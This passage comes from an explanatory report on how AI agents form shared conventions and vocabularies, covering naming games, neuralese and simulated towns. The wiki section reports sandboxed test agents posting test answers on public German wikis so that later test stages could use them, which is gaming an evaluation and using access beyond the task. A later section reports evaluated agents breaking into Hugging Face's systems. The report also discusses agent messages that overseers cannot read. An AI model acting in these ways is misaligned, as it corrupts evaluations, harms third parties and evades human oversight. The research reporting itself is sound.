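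| Pair | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds | Words per description, first 10 rounds | Words per description, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

People soon reduced a figure to a phrase such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 mostly described angles and triangles, and it kept repeating long descriptions that had worked. Models have no natural reason to be brief, as Jones and colleagues point out, and they can look back at every earlier message. The copies' poor start suggests that they did not already share a name for each figure and that they needed the feedback.

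When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed short names that it did not adopt. Players stayed closer to an earlier description if it had succeeded, except that GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing this when it described figures to a person.

A second experiment tested whether style was the obstacle. The researchers gave GPT-5 a new prompt to use analogies, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, and 59% of participants thought GPT-5 was a person. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, and partners reused fewer of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt became brief and highly accurate. That comparison somewhat favours the copies, because the researchers had refined the prompt in games between copies.

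All the AI pairs were copies of one model, so the study doesn't show how GPT-5 would do with a model from another company. Not all such experiments find conventions, either. Jones and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which one partner described pictures of baskets throughout, and accuracy between AI agents fell over the rounds. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents can succeed in games of this kind without forming "conceptual pacts", agreements with a particular partner about what to call a thing. Two copies that repeat a successful description may be doing something simpler than people do when they settle on "the ice skater".

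### Matching without a word, and with one

Agents can sometimes coordinate without a signal. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The players had to pick the same option as an unseen partner. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, it is about 1 for random choices and 5 for complete agreement.

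Models often matched each other as well as people did, but in different ways. People from Nottingham overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list that also included Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, while models split between two answers. People favoured 2000 over the years 1978 to 1981, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. When the researchers told the models to choose as a person from Nottingham would, which gave them a common standard for what stands out, nearly all of them picked Saturday night.

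Different models from one family, such as several versions of Meta's Llama, coordinated substantially better than a mixed group because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often produced a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, a rule that fails whenever the partner sees the list in a different order.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found a similar family effect in a stag hunt, then added a very small amount of talk. Each of four players chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, each hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunters get nothing. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will too. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to do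 so.

When they could not talk, four models from different families never cooperated, while groups made up of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time. When every player could broadcast one nonbinding word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7% in the mixed groups and 100% in the others. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the messages were "stag", the name of the cooperative action. Words such as "together" worked less well because they did not name the action.

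The English word "stag" already had a meaning for all four models, so the mixed groups used it to show which of two known outcomes they were aiming for. They did not have to invent a convention, as players must for the light in Cat and Dog, which starts with no meaning. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues saw GPT-4.1-mini adopt the coordinates that o3 had spelled out.

Understanding the word was enough because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag has no reason to do anything else. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried one-word messages in a game where players put tokens into a shared pot and could pay to punish each other. Each token returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128, as players exploited and punished those who had signalled cooperation. When the researchers changed the rules so that each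 token returned its full value to the giver, messages raised contributions to 100%. The stag hunt experiment used older open models, so newer ones might cooperate more often without messages.

### Reasoning about the partner, or shared habits

Agents may coordinate successfully because they reason about what their partner will think, or because they already share habits of interpretation. In Cat and Dog, shared habits determine p, the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. Reasoning lets Alice estimate p and remove the wall when p is too low. GPT-5 mini did worse when it reasoned more because it overestimated p.

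Habits explain why models of one family match each other more often, and why Gemini did well with its own copy. Unrelated models can share habits too. In another small game Hayler and colleagues tested, models from five developers averaged 9.53 out of 10 with each other because they independently matched letters to numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. Older training methods, which cannot use the labels, score a safe 8. Matching in order is no more rational than the reverse pairing, but it works when all the models do it. The habit probably comes from the text they all learned from.

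Some evidence for reasoning comes from an experiment in which Chirra and colleagues gave the same models two different goals. When asked for programs that would do well with themselves, stronger models wrote more specialised ones, which did comparatively badly with strangers. The same models wrote more compatible programs when asked for ones that would do well with strangers. Since each model had the same habits in both cases, this suggests that it used them differently depending on the goal. But the difference may come partly from how the final program was chosen. Under the first goal the researchers took the program that scored highest with itself, while under the second the model chose. The models' working notes give more direct evidence of reasoning, because they show Claude Fable 5.1 writing alternative partners to test its program against.

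An agent that meets an arbitrary signal for the first time can reason that it lacks a shared convention, but it cannot get one by reasoning alone. Reasoning can help more over repeated meetings, if the agents pay attention to how their signals were received. The tangram results suggest that feedback has limits, because the mixed pairs got the same feedback as the others and still stalled at about 70%. The mixed pairs may have lacked habits that the copies shared. But people may also have struggled to follow or remember long geometric descriptions, which another language model would not. Pairing GPT-5 with Gemini in the same game would help to separate these explanations. If they also stalled near 70%, differences in interpretation would be the likelier cause.

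## How usages spread through groups of agents

In the tangram game, each pair had 50 rounds to get used to one another, but an agent in a large group may face a new partner every time. Agreement between partners doesn't guarantee agreement across the group, because two pairs may settle on different words, which will conflict when the pairs mix. Researchers use the naming game to study how a whole group can reach agreement. The game grew out of Luc Steels's work in the 1990s on how artificial agents could build a shared vocabulary through local negotiation.

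### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 language model agents. It repeats the following steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a list of ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, with a record of its last five interactions (its own choice, its partner's choice and the points).
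3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their memory, which drops its oldest entry.

Each agent's memory starts empty, so it makes its first choice without any history. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a group, and agents earn no points for agreement across the group.

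Each group consisted of copies of one model, either Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With all four models, the whole group came to use a single letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. A round has as many interactions as there are agents, so each agent had played about 30 times by then. Llama 3 groups also agreed on a letter when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

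### Group biases and committed minorities

Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues used a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M. They then tested how firmly a group holds to its choice by filling every agent's memory with one letter and adding a committed minority of agents that always chose the other.

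| Model | Single agents with no memory that chose M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Single agents had no detectable preference on their first move, yet every Llama 3.1 group settled on M. The preference appears once an agent has a history. After failing twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, a Llama 3.1 agent picks M 85% of the time. If it instead played Q against M and then M against Q, it picks Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would pick M after the first history as often as it picked Q after the second. This asymmetry makes M a little more common,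 which gives other agents more successes with M to remember.

So the group's bias does originate in the individual agent, but a test that gives the agent no history will miss it. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), the same research team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues) therefore measured each model's choices for every possible memory and used the results to simulate groups far larger than they could have run directly. They tested four models on 11 pairs of words. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents converged on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

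Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that this regularity is no longer a norm, because repeated runs never produce an alternative. Lewis's definition of a convention similarly requires that another regularity could have served instead, and another word would still have worked for these groups even though they never settled on one.

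The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied even more than the biases. In a controlled experiment with people, about 25% of the group was enough. In the table, the figure runs from one Llama 3 agent in 48 (2%) to 16 Llama 2 agents in 24 (67%). Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs with a shorter memory, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Thresholds also varied in a separate test. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, could estimate a tipping point for seven of 12 open models, and none fell in the human range of 21 to 25%. Two groups tipped at 20%, and five needed 30% or more.

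### Whether the models only remember the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these groups had organised themselves. They pointed out that the experiment's code contains a rule from the classic naming game that makes agents keep only the matched name after a match, so it is trivial that they repeat it. Their main objection was that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments, in which case the agents could be reproducing a published result. They gave the prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what the best move was after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge.

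In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the rule as a standard part of the game. They add that repeating a successful name can hinder group-wide agreement, because different pairs succeed with different names. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. If the agents had followed their own advice and kept using the first letter that worked, the group would have stayed split. They would not have given way to a committed minority either, and Llama 3.1 groups would not have abandoned Q unprompted.

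Barrie and Törnberg show that many models have learned enough to predict agreement, so agreement alone is weak evidence that groups of models develop conventions the way people do. Their objection doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups always chose M, or why Phi and GPT-4o groups chose differently between "her" and "his", since those outcomes could hardly have appeared in training text. The reply is convincing on this point, but its argument from committed minorities is weaker. A model might have learned a more flexible strategy from its training text, such as choosing whatever recent partners chose, and an agent with that strategy would also follow a persistent minority.

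How much the dispute matters depends on the experiment's purpose. A social scientist who uses agents as stand-ins for people needs to know where the behaviour comes from. Its origin matters less to someone predicting which usages will take hold among deployed agents, because those agents will have had the same training as those in the experiment.

Bin Tareaf tested the dispute on the 12 open models and found that a model's ability to name the game did not predict how it played. The experiment also had a flaw at first, because all the agents saw the ten names in the same order. Six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. In the five with complete records, each of the first 20 interactions was already a match on the first name in the list. When every agent got its own shuffled list, these five models still agreed on the same names, but needed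 75 to 129 interactions. They already shared a preference for a name, but the fixed order had hidden the negotiation they needed when the order varied. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so this flaw does not affect their results.

### When the group contains different models

Every group in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, so no agent could have more influence because of its model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. The names were meaningless strings such as "fmhja", and each model's agents began with memories full of that model's string. At each step, one agent said a string and another added it to its memory. The prompt offered no reward and did not mention agreement.

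In all seven families tested, the strongest model's string won most often. When only two models competed, the larger one won between 67% and 83% of the time. Minegishi and colleagues describe the contest with a formula in which xₖ is the share of string k in what the agents say, and wₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it:

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σₗ wₗxₗ²)

A string spreads if its weighted share, which is its strength (wₖ) times its share (xₖ), is above the group's average. For three sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from largest to smallest, the strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. Each string starts with a share of one third, so the weighted shares are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The smallest model's string shrinks immediately, while the largest model's string grows fastest and wins in 78% of the runs. The researchers estimated the strengths from those same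 runs, so the formula is more a description of the outcome than an explanation. They suspect that larger models are harder to sway because they more consistently repeat the majority string in their memory.

A model's size seems to matter more than its family. When the researchers mixed Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5 models of nearly equal size, the three won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to the one third expected by chance. This is weak evidence about different developers, since both Qwen models come from Alibaba. Influence was less even in *KoAGE* (2026), an experiment in which communities of four different models coined shared Korean names. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names adopted. Speaking first does not explain this, because the agent that proposed the winning name had opened the conversation in only eight sessions.

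### A public wiki full of agents

The best evidence from outside the laboratory arose by accident between 24 May and 22 June 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI's test infrastructure made thousands of edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent was working alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, on a timed series of questions that required figures from public statistics websites. It received five or six questions, usually 10 to 90 minutes apart. The agents discovered that the sandbox let them edit the wikis, and they began to post their questions and answers so that agents at an earlier stage of the same test could prepare. Nobody had asked them to cooperate. After the last question, the system destroyed the sandbox, and the agent kept no memory of it.

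Four independent researchers published the record in September 2026. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. Volunteers have since reported likely agent activity on at least 14 other websites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that most of it has no known operator. OpenAI had by then acknowledged only the German wiki case.

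De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the 1,201 usernames that had written at least once on a wiki page about a test question, with their 5,929 edits. An agent could change its name, so usernames don't correspond exactly to agents. The median username was active for two hours. The record is unusual because it preserves the page as it stood before every edit. The wiki had no index, so an agent could look only at the page itself and a list of recent changes. The researchers could therefore reconstruct what an agent could see when it chose a page, a name and the wording of its message.

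The agents tended to choose pages in proportion to how visible the pages were. A page that accounted for a fifth of the 100 most recent changes attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing among the listed pages. The number of agents that had already written on a page mattered much less. Usernames followed a similar pattern. The agents could call themselves anything, but they assembled names such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08" from only 256 pieces. If two in ten of the latest names contained "Scout", about two in ten of the new names did too.

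### The copying rule

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues picked 17 cases in which two forms did the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a test. They described an agent's choice between form A and form B with one rule:

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)r

Here r is the share of form A among the uses an agent sees. The habit a is the probability that the agent writes A when it sees only B, and the habit b is the probability that it writes B when it sees only A. If both habits were zero, the agent would write A with probability r.

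Take "R4" as form A. An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5% of the time, so a is 0.05. Let b be 0.04, and suppose that 80% of the uses on the page are "R4". Then

P(A) = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05 − 0.04) × 0.8 = 0.05 + 0.728 ≈ 0.78

The agent writes "R4" a little less often than it sees it. If the page contained nothing but "R4", the probability would be 0.96.

The 17 cases fall into three kinds. The slope in the table is how much the probability of writing a form rises as the form's share on the page goes from 0 to 100%. A slope of 1 would mean that forms are written in exact proportion to their share on the page.

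| Kind of usage | Example | Slope | Average of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The slopes are not exactly 1 − a − b because the researchers calculated them from each username's first use only, but estimated the habits from all uses. Copying was closest for names that had arisen on the wiki, for which agents had few habits of their own. Habits were strongest in typography, where an agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

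The page in view influenced agents' usage more than the wider wiki did. In 348 cases, one form was more common on the page and the other was more common in recent uses elsewhere. The agents followed the page in 72% of these cases. When the page conflicted with an agent's own earlier usage, the agent followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other two kinds.

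Usage became fairly consistent within each wiki page but differed between pages, whereas groups in the naming game settled on one name. The copying rule helps explain the difference, because an agent that writes a form no more often than it sees it does not strengthen the majority. Agents in the naming game usually choose the majority name more often than they see it, which drives the group to agree. The wiki agents were also spread over hundreds of pages and earned no points for matching.

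De Marzo and colleagues warn that a population like this is easy to steer. Someone without access to the models can plant a usage or a false answer just by writing it on a page before the next agents read it.

### Whether copying is a principle common to AI systems

The record cannot settle this, because all the agents came from one company's test system. It contains no comparison with agents built on Claude or Gemini, which might copy less or have other habits. The naming games suggest that many models are sensitive to recent usage, but that the strength of this tendency and the words they favour vary from model to model.

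If copying is a common principle, it is not peculiar to AI. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the usernames with a standard model of human culture. In the model, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, copying each piece from one of the last 30 names 93% of the time and inventing it otherwise. The model produced 252 distinct pieces, compared with 256 in the actual usernames. With similar settings, it also fits the rise and fall of human first names. Parents and test agents presumably choose names for different reasons, so a good fit is little evidence of what happens inside either.

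It is also uncertain whether the agents copied at all, because nobody logged what they read. De Marzo and colleagues show that what was visible predicts what an agent wrote. But agents with the same test question gathered on the same pages at about the same time, and similar agents with similar tasks might word things alike without reading each other. The names invented on the wiki are evidence against this explanation. If the similarity came only from shared habits, the agents' writing should have matched the page most closely in typography, where their habits were strongest, but it matched most closely in the invented names.

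*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem over a longer period on Moltbook, a discussion site built for AI agents. The study covers 377,018 posts in 42 of the site's communities, drawn from an archive that runs from January to May 2026. The agents ran on various language models. The vocabularies of different communities grew further apart, while posts became significantly more alike in meaning in 12 communities and less alike in eight. Li and colleagues asked whether agents had adapted to their communities or whether the communities had attracted agents that already suited them.

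Li and colleagues looked at agents that were active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. If agents adapt gradually, these agents should have grown more alike, but they did not do so significantly in any of the communities that converged overall. Newcomers already resembled their community in their first post, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the community's typical post, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other community. Agents whose posts were closer to the community's norm also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4. Li and colleagues conclude that communities became distinctive mainly because of which agents joined and stayed.

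The evidence against slow adaptation is fairly good, but the evidence that newcomers already suited their communities is weaker. A first post in a cybersecurity forum will resemble other posts there because of its subject. The agents' public profiles accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how well newcomers fitted, but Li and colleagues did not have the hidden instructions that set each agent's interests and style. Their data are also consistent with the copying that De Marzo and colleagues describe. Agents on Moltbook write with the current thread in their input, so an agent could pick up a community's usage in its first post. It would then look as if it had suited the community before it arrived, and its later posts would show no further change.

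## When people can no longer read what agents say

Readers of the German wiki could soon work out that "R4" and "#4" both meant the fourth question. Other agents have written messages that people could not understand, and news reports tend to call all such messages a secret language. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical, though the summary under its headline mentions only shorthand and new meanings for words.

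Messages between agents can become unreadable to people in at least four ways. Agents may shorten ordinary language, replace it with an arbitrary code, keep ordinary words but change their meanings, or exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. The table uses invented examples to show how each could change the invoice agent's message, "Hold payment 4417".

| Kind of message | What the log might contain | What a reader would need |
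|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | "hld 4417 dup inv" | Knowledge of the job and of earlier messages |
| Arbitrary code | "@K7" | The key, or many examples of what the receiver did next |
| Ordinary words with a local meaning | "Hold payment 4417", where "hold" now means "pay at the end of the month" | To find out that the meaning has changed |
| Vectors | 4,096 numbers | A way to translate them, if any words fit |

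These kinds of unreadable language overlap, because shorthand looks like a code to anyone who missed the earlier messages. Agents could also hide their meaning on purpose, which is a separate problem from drifting into usage that people don't know.

### How "neuralese" came to mean more than vectors

The word "neuralese" was first used for the vectors that neural networks send each other. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied small networks that learned to play cooperative games. In one game, two cars had to cross a junction without seeing each other, and at every step each sent the other a vector. Nobody could tell from the numbers whether the cars were reporting their exact coordinates or only announcing when they entered and left the junction.

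The researchers translated a vector by asking what it would lead a listener to believe. Let z be the message, xₐ what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. The listener's belief is a set of probabilities:

β(z) = p(xₐ | z, x_b)

An English phrase z′ is a good translation if it produces nearly the same belief. The difference between the two is

D = Σ β(z) log(β(z) / β(z′))

where the sum runs over everything the speaker might be seeing. Suppose a vector leaves the listener 90% sure that the other car is at the junction. If "I'm crossing" would leave the listener 88% sure, D is about 0.002. If "going slowly" would leave the listener 50% sure, D is about 0.37, so "I'm crossing" is the better translation. The full method averages D over the situations in which the message is likely to occur.

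Andreas and colleagues give an example of how translation can go wrong when it matches the actions that messages produce instead of the beliefs. A speaker has a separate word for each of three shapes, while the listener's language has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one. The only shape with few sides is large. Of the two with many sides, the hexagon is large and the other is small. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees the right lever but gives the listener a false belief about the shape. Translating it as "many" is closer to the truth, but the listener may then pull the wrong lever. The researchers chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the system. They also proved that, in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener who relies on such translations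 loses at most √(2D) on average, or about 0.06 when D is 0.002.

The method requires the probability that an agent sends each vector in each situation, and transcripts of people playing the same game. It also assumes that both players follow the same policy, as copies would. Someone observing two companies' agents on an open-ended job would probably have neither the probabilities nor the transcripts, and the agents would probably follow different policies.

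The word "neuralese" has since taken on other meanings. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the naming-game experiments, traces its history in *Neuralese in plain English* (2026). According to Baronchelli, the *AI 2027* scenario used it for a model that reasons at length without writing its thoughts down, which extended the word from messages to private reasoning. A research agenda from 2025 kept neuralese separate from reasoning that remains in text but has become hard to read. In December 2026, Microsoft warned about neuralese in a much broader sense, as any AI reasoning or communication that people cannot see or cannot understand.

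Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented this as something agents already do, and the company's draft code of conduct forbids its models to reason or communicate in neuralese. But Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, notes that Smith did not identify the agents or say how common the practice is, and that the known cases come from controlled experiments. Because the definition is so broad, readers can easily mistake odd wording for evidence that agents are exchanging vectors. The cases in the rest of this section all involve text, so none is neuralese in the 2017 sense.

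### The Facebook bots that drifted from English

In the same year, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained bots at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Each bot had its own point values for the items, hidden from the other, and the two had to agree on how to divide the items. If they reported different deals, both scored 0. The bots first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human negotiations. They then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a bot negotiates many times and the choices that led to high scores become more likely.

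When both bots learned this way, their messages drifted away from human language. Their scores depended only on how they divided the items, so nothing rewarded them for writing English, and each could adjust to the other's odd phrasing. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a bot writing something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest. The words are English and the repeated "i" may be a way of counting, but a reader would have to compare many messages with the deals that followed to be sure.

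The researchers therefore trained only one bot, which had to get its points from a fixed partner that had learned only to imitate human dialogue. After every four reinforcement updates, they gave the learning bot one update on the human negotiations. The best version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, beat the fixed bot by 8.3 points to 4.2 on average. Against people, it scored 4.6 to their 4.2. Reinforcement learning still moved the bot's wording slightly away from that of people, though Lewis and colleagues point out that the bot may simply have been saying different things.

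Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down after they invented a language, and many implied that the company was afraid of them. Kahn, who interviewed the researcher Dhruv Batra, writes that this was false. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and their work continued.

People became alarmed again in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook seemed to be asking for private channels. A researcher traced two of the three most widely shared screenshots to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. The models behind the agents had also finished training, so their weights could not drift as the Facebook bots' had. But agents with fixed weights can still develop new usages by adjusting to whatever is in their input, as the agents on the German wiki seem to have done.

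### The doctor and the stranger

A research team led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby built a platform called GlossoGen to study how this happens. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes its main task, in which a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, has fallen ill on Earth. A stranger who can see its symptoms but knows nothing about its anatomy rings a doctor who knows the medicine but cannot see the patient. The stranger describes the symptoms, the doctor says what to do, and the stranger reports how the Veyru responds. The Veyru gets worse while they talk, so long messages leave less time to treat it. The agents repeat the task over many rounds.

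In one experiment, an instruction began as a full English sentence and shrank within several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. Agents also developed their own language in a second task, a game of spot the differences. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

According to *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a report by the Indian news site ummid.com, this happened only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, could discuss their strategy between rounds, and ran on the most capable current models. The first condition fits the results of the tangram game, where long messages carried no penalty and copies of GPT-5 became brief only when the researchers asked them to.

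Once a code existed, agents could learn it by watching others use it, even if they ran on weaker models that could not have invented it. One capable agent might therefore be enough to introduce a code to a group.

The researchers describe the results as new languages, with their own vocabularies and grammars, but the agents may have been writing English in a different form. Suppose the doctor and the stranger agreed between rounds that "D" would stand for "give a dose" and "8" for "eight drops". Anyone with a record of that discussion could then read the code as English. The case for a new language would be stronger if the meanings had grown out of use and no agent had ever stated them in English. It would also help to know whether agents understand new combinations of characters. If they do, the parts have their own meanings and some rule for joining them. Otherwise, "@D8fB" may just be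 a label for one whole instruction.

GlossoGen records everything the agents do, so researchers can test these possibilities. A person who has only the coded message cannot read it in either case. The difference matters to someone with the full record, because if the message is encoded English, the key may be written there.

Developers also have a reason to encourage compact codes, because every token takes time and costs money. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, researchers have agents invent compact notations for reasoning and keep the ones that lead to correct answers with the fewest tokens, whether or not people can read them.

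The ummid.com report gives an example of the same process outside the laboratory, from July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating agents when some of them began to use an unsanctioned message board, and a group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Baronchelli, citing an investigation by the research group METR, recounts that they used "HOLD" and "VETO" to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure. One agent coined "RESETWATCH" in a message about a reset, and another gave that name to a system that logged when their environment was reset. These terms show that working agents coin names and adopt each other's, but they are weaker evidence that such agents drift into opaque codes, since an English speaker could guess roughly what each term meant.

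### Sixteen days in a simulated town

The most widely reported case comes from Emergence, a company in New York. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests give agents a single task and a score within minutes or hours, whereas agents in real use may run for weeks or months. The company therefore builds simulated towns where agents live side by side for long periods.

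*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the second experiment, which ran for 16 days in eight towns of ten agents each. In seven towns, every agent ran on the same model, and the eighth had a mixture. The agents had access to more than 120 tools, real news and New York's weather. *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that they had a currency and a reputation system, which gave them a lot to say about trust.

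Within days, the researchers could no longer understand many of the messages. The share approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and it passed 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town but stayed below 5% for almost the entire run in the Qwen and Mistral towns. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day. Some of the agents' phrases do have known meanings:

| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses |
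|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean null" | GPT | A check found no signal, and that counts as evidence | 863 |
| "Name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "Cold read" | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "The ledger remembers" | Mistral | Actions go on record and will count later | About 5,000 |

Knowing a few of these meanings makes stranger sentences readable. A Claude agent wrote about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the paper had improved with each of three independent reviews. SmarterArticles uses this example to argue that the agents were compressing ordinary language rather than writing in cipher. The argument is convincing for this sentence, but it may not hold for phrases such as "mouthless action-change", which the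 researchers could not interpret.

Some of those phrases may have had no definite meaning. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, found that some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. The percentages measure how often people failed to understand a message, not whether the agents understood it. Fluent replies don't prove understanding either, as the Fibonacci conversations showed. To show that "mouthless action-change" meant something, a researcher would have to find that reading it changed agents' behavior in a consistent way.

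Baronchelli also cautions that, contrary to the headlines, the experiment did not show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Emergence ran each town only once, so the gap between Gemini and Mistral could reflect a difference between the models or just chance. The company analysed its own experiment, and in late September it had not yet released the full transcripts outsiders would need to check the language findings.

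Still, the counts are good evidence that phrases with local meanings spread without instruction. New phrases don't always make messages hard to follow, since the Mistral agents repeated theirs thousands of times and remained readable. Seven of the towns each contained copies of a single model, which might pick up each other's phrases unusually easily. The mixed town is therefore the best evidence about systems from different developers, and "cold read" spread there too.

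### Plain words that mean something else

Readers can see that a string like "@D8fB" is a code, but agents can also use ordinary words as codes. In a later study, Baronchelli and colleagues had groups of ten agents play a guessing game with six objects that had no features to tell them apart. Agents that ran on Alibaba's Qwen model called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although they had no information about colour. Anyone who read the log would have assumed that "red" described the object, but the agents used it only as a name.

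The researchers then ran 20 new groups and compared the words that agents used in the last 20 rounds. Two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time, so even members of one group would often have confused each other. Comparing different groups was harder because the objects had no features, and so an object in one group had no natural counterpart in another. Two groups with similar vocabularies could seem to disagree just because they had given the same words to different objects. The researchers therefore matched objects across groups in whatever way gave the highest agreement. Agents from different groups still agreed only 16% of the time, which shows that the groups had developed quite different vocabularies. Someone who had learned one group's words would have misread most of another's.

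Outside controlled games, Baronchelli and colleagues followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and Moltbook. Most names stayed local, but a few spread widely. About half of the names that many agents adopted in Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared in April or later.

In the simulated towns, a name could also become part of a tool. An agent could build a tool and propose it to the town. If the town voted to register it, every agent could call it by name. The agents built 50 such tools, 29 of which were used by at least eight of the ten agents in a town. An agent that calls a tool uses the builder's definitions, even if it doesn't know what they are.

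"Clean null" went through this change. Agents first used the phrase for a claim they had tested properly without finding an effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a tool for grading claims. Suppose the tool returns CLEAN_NULL for the claim that a new market rule raised prices. A programmer may read "null" as a missing value, its usual meaning in programming, conclude that the test produced no data, and run it again. The agents would consider the matter settled and drop the claim.

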